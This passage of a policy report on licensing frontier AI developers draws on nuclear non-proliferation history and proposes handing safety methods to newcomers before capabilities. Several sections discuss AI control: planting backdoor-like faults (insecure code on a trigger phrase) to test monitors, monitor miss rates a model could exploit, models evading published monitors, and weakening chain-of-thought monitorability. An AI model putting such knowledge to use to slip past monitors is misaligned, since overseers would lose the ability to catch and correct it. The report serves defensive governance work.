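Within the 35-second limit, 1,200 agents would have almost 12 hours of working time between them. The larger delay would probably come before the order, while people noticed the problem and decided what to do. A licence could therefore require automatic monitors that halt a job before staff investigate. Inspectors would also need to measure how often the monitors stopped harmless work, since staff might otherwise be tempted to switch them off.

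### Arguments about a small group

A small first group is easier to inspect and to stop. An authority with 20 trained inspectors could post four at each of five companies, but only one at each of 20. With five companies, it could also stop all work above the threshold by issuing five orders.

Critics mainly object that the first licensees would be hard to displace. They would earn money from models nobody else could build, attract the best staff and build up a safety record that later applicants would lack. OpenAI's own blueprint warns against "locking today's industry structure into law". The authority could reduce this advantage by letting newcomers build a record with models below the licensing threshold or on the international developer's models. It could also make licences expire, so that incumbents would have to compete with new applicants to renew them.

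Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there, and the authority will depend on licensees for much of what it knows. A government could also abuse the process by favouring companies that please it, which is why Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism. Published criteria would help with both problems because outsiders could check each decision against them. The authority should publish these criteria but keep the test questions secret.

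Open criteria would do little for poorer states. A developer in a poor country might satisfy every rule on safety and ownership and still be unable to buy 32,000 chips or pay for security against foreign intelligence services. Reserving places for such developers would also do little unless the places came with funding.

A better answer is for the authority to run a shared, secure data centre and rent time in it to approved developers, who would then not need their own chips or guards. Metering would be easier, and inspectors could cover several developers from one building. The drawbacks are that thieves would have a single valuable target and that the host country could threaten to cut off access. Using two sites in different countries would weaken that threat, but both would need guarding.

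### Admitting a second licensee

A race could restart as soon as the authority admitted a second company. Suppose a sole licensee has a model that will earn $1 billion a month until it becomes obsolete in two years. The company can release the model now, with a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident, or test it for three more months and cut the chance to 4 per cent. An incident would cost the company $60 billion in damages and lost business.

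Now suppose the authority admits a rival with an equally good model. If the two release together, they split the market. If one releases first, it has the whole market for three months and keeps two thirds of it afterwards. All these figures are invented to illustrate how the incentives change.

| Situation | Licensee's revenue | Expected cost of an incident | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, tests for three months | $21 billion | $2.4 billion | $18.6 billion |
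| Alone, releases at once | $24 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion |
| Both companies test | $10.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Releases at once while the rival tests | $17 billion | $6 billion | $11 billion |
| Tests while the rival releases at once | $7 billion | $2.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Both release at once | $12 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |

The sole licensee does slightly better by testing. When there are two licensees, each does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the tests, and each ends up with $6 billion instead of the $8.1 billion it would have had if both had tested. The chance of at least one incident is 19 per cent, compared with 4 per cent with a sole licensee and about 8 per cent if both had tested.

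Higher liability could restore the incentive to test. A sole licensee benefits from testing if an incident would cost it more than $50 billion. With two licensees, that cost must exceed about $108 billion for each to prefer testing regardless of what the other does, but few companies could pay that much.

A compulsory three-month test for both companies would be simpler, and both would gain from it. They might hesitate to agree on one privately, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can work together on safety. A rule from the authority would provide that certainty without letting the companies set its terms.

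Compulsory testing would not end the race, because each company could still rush its training to start the test sooner. The lead would be worth even more if the new model could help build its successor, and OpenAI expects AI-accelerated research to increase the pressure on developers. The authority could cap both licensees' training at the same level and delay the use of new models for research, as the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would. If the international developer also sells access to its models, the first licensee would already have a rival, so the authority should have these rules in place before granting the first licence.

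A second licensee would also make it easier to punish the first. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a maximum fine of $1 million a day for each violation, about 3 per cent of revenue for a company earning $1 billion a month. Suspension would hurt far more, but an authority might hesitate to suspend a sole licensee that hospitals and governments depended on. If there were two, many customers could move to the other company, and the suspended one would have to win them back.

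## How civilian nuclear technology was opened, and what could be taken back

Nuclear energy is the closest historical parallel to an exclusive phase in AI. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. When that plan failed, the American government kept its own monopoly for eight years, then opened much of the field to companies and other countries. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries spent decades trying to withdraw some of that access.

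### Which activities were dangerous

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of uranium-235, the form (isotope) that makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. A bomb maker can enrich natural uranium to raise that share, or use it to fuel a reactor, which turns some of the more common uranium-238 into plutonium. Civilian nuclear power needs much of the same equipment.

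Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to study international control. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous activity itself and license the safe ones.

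The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing uranium-235 or plutonium, and turning these into a weapon. A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous, although nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone. So did any plant that operators could adapt, with small changes, to solve one of these problems. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators wanted.

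| Activity | Who could carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Anyone | No danger that justified a limit |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Countries and private bodies | Too little material, of the wrong quality, even if someone combined the fuel of many reactors |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel | Countries and companies, under some supervision | Two or three years from diverting the fuel to a small number of bombs |
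| Mining and refining uranium | The authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The authority | Produces bomb material |
| Making and separating plutonium | The authority | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority | Leads directly to weapons |

Denatured fuel contains an added isotope that makes the fuel hard to use in a bomb but leaves it useful in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot remove the added isotope, because it is the same element as the fissile isotope.

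The consultants opposed giving the authority a total monopoly. They wrote that it would be "hard to live under" and that its restrictions might eventually lose the scheme its support. They also wanted competition in the safe fields to keep the authority's experts in touch with outsiders. But the safe fields would still have depended on the authority, because safe power reactors would burn fuel that only the authority could make, and each kilowatt they generated would require about one kilowatt in the authority's own plants.

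*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) said of the line between safe and dangerous activities that "it will not stay fixed," and that no control agency deserved confidence unless it could keep re-examining that line. Within two weeks of publication, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including two of the report's five consultants, cast doubt on the report's own line. They warned in a State Department release that denaturing nuclear material by adding an isotope could not alone make it safe. They said a country could build a plant to remove the isotope, and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, in one to three years. Other countries should not rely on having even one year unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

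Later evidence added to the doubts. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much more of the unwanted isotopes than weapon makers prefer. An authority that had opened power reactors on the 1946 assumptions would have needed to supervise them more strictly. An AI authority may also have to tighten control over work it has already opened, so it should make the first licences in any newly opened field short.

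Removing a dangerous subject from an AI model's training data resembles denaturing, but retraining can undo the removal far more easily, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models.

### The stages of the Baruch Plan

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Plants and stockpiles would take years to move or duplicate, so negotiators could schedule their transfer. Theory could spread by word of mouth or in a written note. Acheson's committee, in its covering letter to Barnard and colleagues' report, suggested four stages of disclosure:

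- During the negotiations, the United States would reveal enough for other governments to judge whether the plan could work.
- Once the authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
- When it was ready to run production plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
- It would learn how to build a bomb only when it took over research on explosives.

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year weapons programme. The authority would take control of physical assets in a similar order, starting with raw materials. Existing American plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed.

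Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations on 14 June. He kept most of the consultants' scheme and added punishments that no great power could veto. The authority's charter would either fix the stages or set out how to move from one to the next. The United States would give up national control as far as each stage required and would stop making bombs once an adequate control system was working.

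All these stages led to the monopoly, and neither the consultants nor Baruch set a date or condition for ending it. Outsiders could take on more activities only if someone moved an activity from the dangerous list to the safe one, and Baruch wanted the charter to allow such revisions.

The Soviet government proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, then agree on controls. The American sequence would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet one would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what others were building.

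At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Department of Energy's *international control*, an official history, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

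A better timetable might not have saved the plan, because the Soviet government also rejected international ownership of its plants and was working on its own bomb. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build one, while the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant guessed three or four. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. Countries that propose to share a lead in AI could misjudge its length as badly as Groves did, and might lose it while they argue about the stages.

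### The American monopoly, 1946 to 1954

Congress created a national monopoly before the talks had finished. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Researchers could hold small amounts, but the AEC still owned the material and had to recall it from anyone who broke its safety rules or used it for an undisclosed purpose.

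The act also created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly all information about nuclear weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that such information was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even someone with no connection to the government. An early draft of the law would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. The drafters found it hard to separate the two, and the final act controlled both.

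The act set two conditions for relaxing its controls. Americans could not exchange information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress had declared that "effective and enforceable" international safeguards existed. Before the AEC could license an industrial use, it had to report on the expected social, political, economic and international effects, then wait 90 days while Congress was in session. The second condition would be worth copying for AI, because it required officials to assess the consequences of a use before they allowed it.

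### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a new international agency to the United Nations. The United States, the Soviet Union and other powers would give it uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles, and it would use the material for medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. His programme became known as Atoms for Peace.

Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, argues that the proposal was partly propaganda, meant to draw attention away from the growing American arsenal, which went from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Eisenhower's aides suggested donating an amount of material that the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match.

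Companies lobbied for freer exports of encryption and computers, but they showed little enthusiasm for nuclear power. General Electric and Westinghouse would not develop reactors without financial guarantees. In October 1953 the AEC announced that it would build a demonstration plant itself in Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and run reactors under licence. Commercial licences could last up to 40 years and could not be exclusive. Applicants had to meet safety standards, share technical data with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and show that their activities would serve a useful purpose in proportion to the amount of nuclear material used. Companies under foreign control could not hold a licence. The attorney general had up to 90 days to advise whether a proposed licence would harm competition. The government still owned the fissionable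 material. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take the material back and run the plants itself.

The 1954 act weakened both of the earlier conditions. Congress had never declared that international safeguards existed. The act kept the requirement for them but allowed exceptions wide enough for Atoms for Peace to go ahead. Instead of the report on effects and the 90-day wait, it required only a written AEC finding that a type of reactor had practical value. Drafters of relaxation conditions for AI should assume that governments may rewrite an inconvenient one, and should require the same majority to change a condition as to adopt it.

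The act required a formal agreement with foreign partners. The agreement's main elements were the terms of the cooperation and promises to maintain security, not to use the material for any military purpose, and not to pass material or secrets to anyone unauthorised. The president had to approve each agreement, which then lay before a congressional committee for 30 days.

### What the United States released

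Section 142 of the 1954 act required the AEC to review its secrets continuously and release whatever it could publish "without undue risk" to national security. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the AEC needed the Defence Department's agreement, and the president settled disputes. The section contained no procedure for taking back information after it was published.

By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, according to Krige. They fully declassified about a third, opened about a quarter to engineers with a limited clearance, and left the rest, more than 40 per cent, under the old restrictions. The United States, Britain and Canada also shared a guide to what each could declassify, and in 1956 they revised it to release more about civilian reactors.

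Hundreds of scientists and engineers gathered in Geneva in August 1955 for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. American and Soviet researchers discussed reactors relatively openly for the first time since the war, and also used the meeting to find out how far their rivals had got. Governments published papers on the chemistry of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, among other subjects. Separation was on the 1946 list of dangerous activities, and anyone who wanted plutonium for a bomb would need the same chemistry.

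Weapon design and much of the technology for enriching uranium stayed classified. The 1954 act barred sharing weapon design under civilian agreements, but it allowed the president to share data on producing fissionable material, an activity Lilienthal's consultants would have left to the international authority.

The American contribution of nuclear material grew from 100 to 40,000 kilograms. By early 1957 the United States had 43 bilateral agreements and had offered the new international agency 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to a joint progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957). In poorer countries the programme concentrated on training, research facilities and the use of isotopes in medicine and agriculture. Officials had learned that many governments expected cheap electricity much sooner than anyone could provide it.

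In the United States, companies gradually entered the nuclear power industry. The Atomic Energy Commission's *12th report* records basic regulations for the new industry and construction permits for three power reactors. By early 1957, eight private groups were building or planning nuclear plants without direct government money.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower had proposed, opened in July 1957. Its statute provided for inspections, but the agency had not yet built an organisation to carry them out. The United States had not inspected anything under its own agreements either, since it had not yet shipped much enriched uranium to any one country.

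The State Department and AEC already saw a gap in these safeguards. The official objective was to stop countries from diverting the material they received. The agencies wrote that the new material countries would produce with imported equipment was an "equally if not more important" problem. They also noted that India seemed determined to avoid safeguards. An AI authority could leave the same gap if it tracked the models it released but not new models trained on their outputs.

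### Benefits and harms

Reactors now supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and doctors use reactor-made isotopes in tens of millions of procedures a year. Not all of this is due to Atoms for Peace, because Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reactor programmes of their own. But without the programme, many smaller countries would probably have waited years longer for a research reactor and trained staff.

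The opening also gave inspectors a reason to be in those countries. The IAEA now applies safeguards in more than 180 states, most of which accepted them when they joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of weapons account for part of the difference. Still, inspections might have been much harder to negotiate if suppliers had offered nothing in return.

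But civilian help made some weapons programmes easier. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in research reactor fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union, even though the fuel was under IAEA safeguards. The 1991 Gulf War ended that effort before Iraq could build a bomb.

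### India's test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) it needed. India promised both suppliers to use what they sent for peaceful purposes. Neither contract provided for international inspections.

CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could supply itself. The reactor could make about nine kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least one bomb. In 1964 India completed a plant to separate the plutonium. It used a process that American scientists had developed and declassified. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained or worked at American nuclear facilities over these two decades.

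The United States told India in 1970 that it would regard an explosion using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor as a breach of the contract. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India's promise of peaceful use did not define "peaceful", and some American officials had promoted nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours.

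India could probably have built a bomb without the foreign-supplied CIRUS reactor, because it had able physicists, its own uranium and a strong motive after China's first nuclear test in 1964. But it would have taken longer and cost more.

A second import shows how much the terms mattered. The American company General Electric built two power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, which started commercial operation in 1969. The agreement allowed inspections, and the reactors needed enriched uranium, which India could not make. India did not use Tarapur's plutonium in the test. The comparison is imperfect because CIRUS was already available and better suited to making bomb material, but India also had more to lose by misusing Tarapur, since it needed new fuel deliveries every few years. A country would depend on its supplier in the same way if it used an AI model hosted elsewhere, but not if it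 held the weights.

### Tightening the rules after 1974

The test led seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common guidelines. Buyers had to accept safeguards on what they imported, and suppliers would be cautious about selling enrichment and plutonium separation plants. Canada had already ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Under American pressure, France withdrew from contracts to supply separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

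These measures restricted new sales, but Congress also tried to change the terms of old ones with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. Countries without recognised nuclear weapons status now had to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities if they wanted American reactors or fuel. Existing customers had about two years to comply, and the president had to try to renegotiate their agreements.

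India refused, arguing that Congress could not change the contract on its own, because the United States had promised in a 1963 agreement to supply Tarapur's fuel for 30 years. India also argued that if deliveries stopped, its own obligations would end too, and it would be free to separate the plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel. American regulators declined to approve two shipments in 1980, but Carter overruled them to preserve the safeguards at Tarapur and good relations with India. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them go ahead.

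In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel. Inspections at Tarapur continued, but India still did not accept them at its other plants. So the new law lost the United States a customer without achieving its main aim in India. It might have worked better if no other country had been willing to supply the fuel. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule on inspections, which largely solved the problem of alternative suppliers, but in 2008 it exempted India at the request of the United States.

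Friendly customers resisted as well. The European Community did not conclude a new agreement on the terms Congress wanted until the mid-1990s, and American presidents issued yearly waivers so that trade could continue. An AI authority that wants to be able to tighten its terms should therefore write that power into the first licence, because it will have far less leverage once a licensee has built its business on the old terms.

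### Bringing the fuel back

Recovering reactor fuel went better, though it took decades. The first research reactors that the United States exported used uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which is impractical for a bomb. From the 1960s, suppliers increasingly sent uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, which is suitable for weapons, because scientists wanted more neutrons for experiments.

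In 1978 the United States began to develop denser fuel, so that reactors could do nearly the same work with uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. From 1996 it offered to take back used American fuel from dozens of countries, and from 2002 it paid to return Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia. Operators had good reasons to cooperate, because they could get rid of waste that was expensive to guard, and they could often get replacement fuel.

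By the mid-2020s, American officials said they had removed or confirmed the disposal of more than seven tonnes of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. More than 30 countries had given up all their highly enriched uranium, and over 100 reactors and isotope plants had switched to safer fuel or closed. Dozens of other research reactors still used highly enriched uranium.

The recovery was far from complete. GAO reported in 2011 that, in 1993, American agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium the country had exported, less than 7 per cent. Most of the rest was probably in allied countries, and uncertainty about its location does not mean that anyone had stolen it. But the United States had not required its customers to report regularly on what they held. A supplier has to arrange for such accounting before the first delivery,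 even for a material as easy to count as uranium.

### Why knowledge was harder to recover

Secrecy sometimes worked when it began before publication. Quist describes how physicists in the United States chose in 1940 not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If the Americans had published their figure, no later order could have taken that knowledge back from the Germans.

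After Geneva, governments could no longer keep the chemistry of plutonium separation from a country with competent chemists. They could still refuse to sell it a separation plant, as France refused Pakistan, but Pakistan had already begun to pursue uranium enrichment as well. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, had taken home designs for uranium enrichment centrifuges, a technology the Netherlands had classified. The Netherlands prosecuted Khan in his absence but could not get the designs back, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

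Libya shows most clearly that equipment is easier to take back than knowledge. When it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, American and British officials knew what they were looking for, and within weeks an aircraft had carried the most sensitive equipment and documents to Tennessee. Investigators later found digital copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to members of Khan's network in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had seized, but nobody could establish how many other copies existed. Copies of published AI weights would be just as hard to trace, and each copy would already be the finished product, whereas Khan's customers still had to build the machines.

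## Giving new developers safety methods before capabilities

Under Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign engineers to run reactors before the new international agency had organised any inspections. An AI authority could reverse that order by first giving new developers methods for testing, monitoring and securing advanced models, and letting them build such models only after they had shown they could use the methods.

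### What would go out first

New developers could receive incident records and security standards at once, since they need working security before they have anything worth stealing. Evaluation suites, sets of tests for a model's abilities and behaviour, could follow. The developers would next receive monitoring tools, which check what a model is doing while it works, and interpretability methods, which researchers use to study how the activity inside a model produces its answers. Staff from the international developer would teach newcomers to use all of these. Permission to train above the reserved capability line would come last.

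One argument for teaching safety methods first is that developers often neglect the ones that already exist. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, contributed to the document. A new developer that learns these methods on someone else's model, with no product to launch, has less reason to skip them.

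The authority could provide a practice model in its own secure data centre, where trainees could study the model's internal activity without taking the weights away. Ordinary hosted access would be enough for learning to run evaluations, but not for learning interpretability.

Staff are the hardest item on the list to control. An engineer who has monitored the international developer's models will also know something about how it trains them, and might share that with a new employer. Choosing staff to teach who work only on monitoring and security would reduce this risk but not remove it.

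### The handover test

To test a newcomer, the authority could plant faults in a model, such as a habit of writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and ask the newcomer to find them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar exercise, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed.

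The number of planted faults determines how low a miss rate the test can establish. If a developer's monitors miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions, their chance of catching 59 planted faults in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A perfect score on 59 would therefore make the authority 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 5 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 per cent would take a perfect score on 299. Even a 5 per cent miss rate is poor protection, because a model that made ten independent attempts would have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one past the monitors.

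Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, so the authority should include faults that the international developer has found in its own models. It should also use a different set of faults for each applicant.

Other parts of the test would examine the organisation. Examiners could run the same shutdown drills and false-alarm checks that a licence would later require. They could also give staff the logs of a past incident and ask them to work out what happened and write a report that another developer could use.

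The authority would also need to know that the developer had tested the model it claimed to have tested. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) recommends joint research on verifiable audits, whose results outsiders can confirm.

### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons provide a precedent for giving safety technology to a rival. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were mounted on allied aircraft and missiles. That December a Defence Department official, John McNaughton, described them at a public conference in Michigan. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war.

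In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan.

In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to protect warheads and nuclear material. Their scientists had already cooperated in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. American and Chinese laboratories also began exchanges in the 1990s, but the United States did not share its warhead locks with China, and the exchanges ended amid accusations of Chinese espionage. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered offering the locks to Pakistan but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. The United States instead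 gave Pakistan training and equipment such as helicopters and detectors.

Ding's explanation depends on how complex the technology is. The locks of the early 1960s were simple enough that an official could convey the idea in a speech without revealing anything important about the weapons, and Soviet engineers could then build their own. Later locks were more sophisticated and more closely tied to the warhead's design. Teaching someone to build those requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together, and long contact between experts creates more chances for secrets to leak. Governments are more likely to accept that risk when the experts on both sides already know and trust one another.

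Four cases cannot rule out other explanations. In the 1990s Russia was poor, and the United States was paying for much of the work because it feared theft. Relations with China were getting worse. But hostility alone does not explain the pattern, because McNaughton gave his speech less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

If Ding is right, an AI authority can share incident formats and security standards as documents, but it should start exchanges on interpretability and monitoring years before it grants the first licence. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the locks that later cooperation may depend on contact between experts now.

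A developer might also be suspicious, as Pakistan was, and fear that the authority's monitoring software contained a hidden way into its systems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. This approach would suit tools that check how much computing power a company uses, but it is riskier for monitors, because a developer or a model can evade a published monitor more easily.

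### How a safety method can raise capability

The main objection to sending safety methods first is that some of them also make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. Researchers developed it largely to make models do what people want, and it has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent.
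3. Developers train the original model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model probably knew less, but it was better at following instructions. The method then helped to turn language models into popular products. Bucknall and colleagues note that users can still trick models trained with it into producing harmful output, so developers gained a much more useful product but only limited protection.

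RLHF also gives a developer much of what it needs for other kinds of reinforcement learning. If the developer replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct, much the same process can teach a model to solve mathematics problems or write working code.

An authority would gain nothing by withholding RLHF, because researchers published it in 2017. The objection applies to unpublished methods, and some of these would reveal much more than others.

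### Sorting methods by what they give away

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of safety research for risks such as advancing dangerous capabilities and exposing secrets. They judged that rivals could work together more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. The table draws mainly on their analysis, though they did not assess interpretability as a separate area. The last column shows only one way to manage the risks.

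| Method | What it might give away | How to hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and report formats | Very little, since they codify shared knowledge | Publish |
| General software for running evaluations | Little | Publish |
| Standards for protecting weights | Weak points, if they describe a real company's defences | Publish the standard but not anyone's defences |
| Tools for verifying compute use | Details of chips and site security | Develop jointly and in the open |
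| Monitoring systems | Ways to evade the monitor | Give to trainees in confidence |
| Interpretability methods | Possibly ideas for better model designs | Teach in the authority's data centre |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Techniques for raising performance, and a target to aim at | Run the tests for the developer |
| Shared research computers | Computing power for other projects | Approve and meter each job |

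The evaluation suite should not be released in full, because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also help developers improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some companies later built the instruction into their systems.

Casper and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals can often share much of this research with little or no competitive disadvantage. RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and focus on incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. That advice suits two countries in open competition. During an exclusive phase, the reserved capability line would limit what newcomers could do with a leaked method. But if the line were set in compute, a leak that improved algorithmic efficiency would let them build more capable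 systems without crossing it.

Governments have started with the least revealing material. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel works better if both sides agree on what counts as an incident, and Bucknall and colleagues recommend working on a common definition.

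### Publishing a quarter of a company's research computing

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring frontier companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, eventually about 25 per cent, on safety research that they publish, or to donate that computing power to outside safety organisations. This rule would increase the supply of safety methods.

The rule would start at about 5 per cent, which the project considers tolerable even if companies spent it all on capabilities. Companies would publish the results and code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors with full access to the records to keep more of this material secret, but the auditors would ensure that any capability gains were made public. The government would adjust these terms until the work produced safety progress without too much capability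 progress, and then raise the share.

The project chose publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Much of the work is both, and companies know far more about it than any regulator. With publication, a company that used its safety share to improve its products would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

Publishing safety research also has drawbacks. Companies might avoid using their production code in safety experiments for fear of exposing it, which would make the results less relevant to the models people use. The published work would also help everyone build stronger AI. One of the project's projections assumes that companies use 25 per cent of their computing for published safety research and 5 per cent for capabilities, and that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would. This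 spillover would double the effective effort on capabilities. The project's wider plan, AI 2040, would go further and publish all AI research.

The rule might still slow a race more than safety standards alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories under a White House accord of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because companies can still devote as much computing power as they like to research. A compulsory safety share would limit that choice.

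The incentive would be much weaker for an international developer. With no competitors above the line, it would lose little by publishing a capability gain, so auditors would have to separate safety work from capabilities work. Publishing results would also help anyone trying to build stronger models below the line. The authority could require the developer to spend a quarter of its computing on safety and release the results to its auditors first. The auditors would then decide what newcomers should receive.

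### Tools that expire

A new AI model may defeat safety tools that worked on the previous one, whereas a warhead does not learn to get around its lock. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) but warned that it might be fragile.

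In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models are harder to oversee by reading their visible reasoning. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than its researchers expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

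Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. The training made monitoring easier in all three models tested, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately degraded. However, such models may be easier to repair than a more capable one that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

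A pass in the handover test should therefore cover only one generation of models, and the developer should have to pass again before building the next. The international developer could first try the existing safety tools on its own model at the new level. If the tools failed, the authority would not raise the capability limit until someone had better ones.

Licensees would also need a fallback for models they were already running, in case a safety tool stopped working after further training. They could limit a model's network access and require human approval for its riskier actions, since neither measure depends on reading the model's reasoning. Both slow the work down, so the handover test should include a week in which the developer must operate with its reasoning monitors switched off.

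## How the snapback on Iran sanctions worked

After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States had to renegotiate with its customers to get stricter terms, and India refused. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to avoid this problem by agreeing in advance how sanctions would return. They used a snapback, under which lifted restrictions return automatically unless a vote keeps them lifted.

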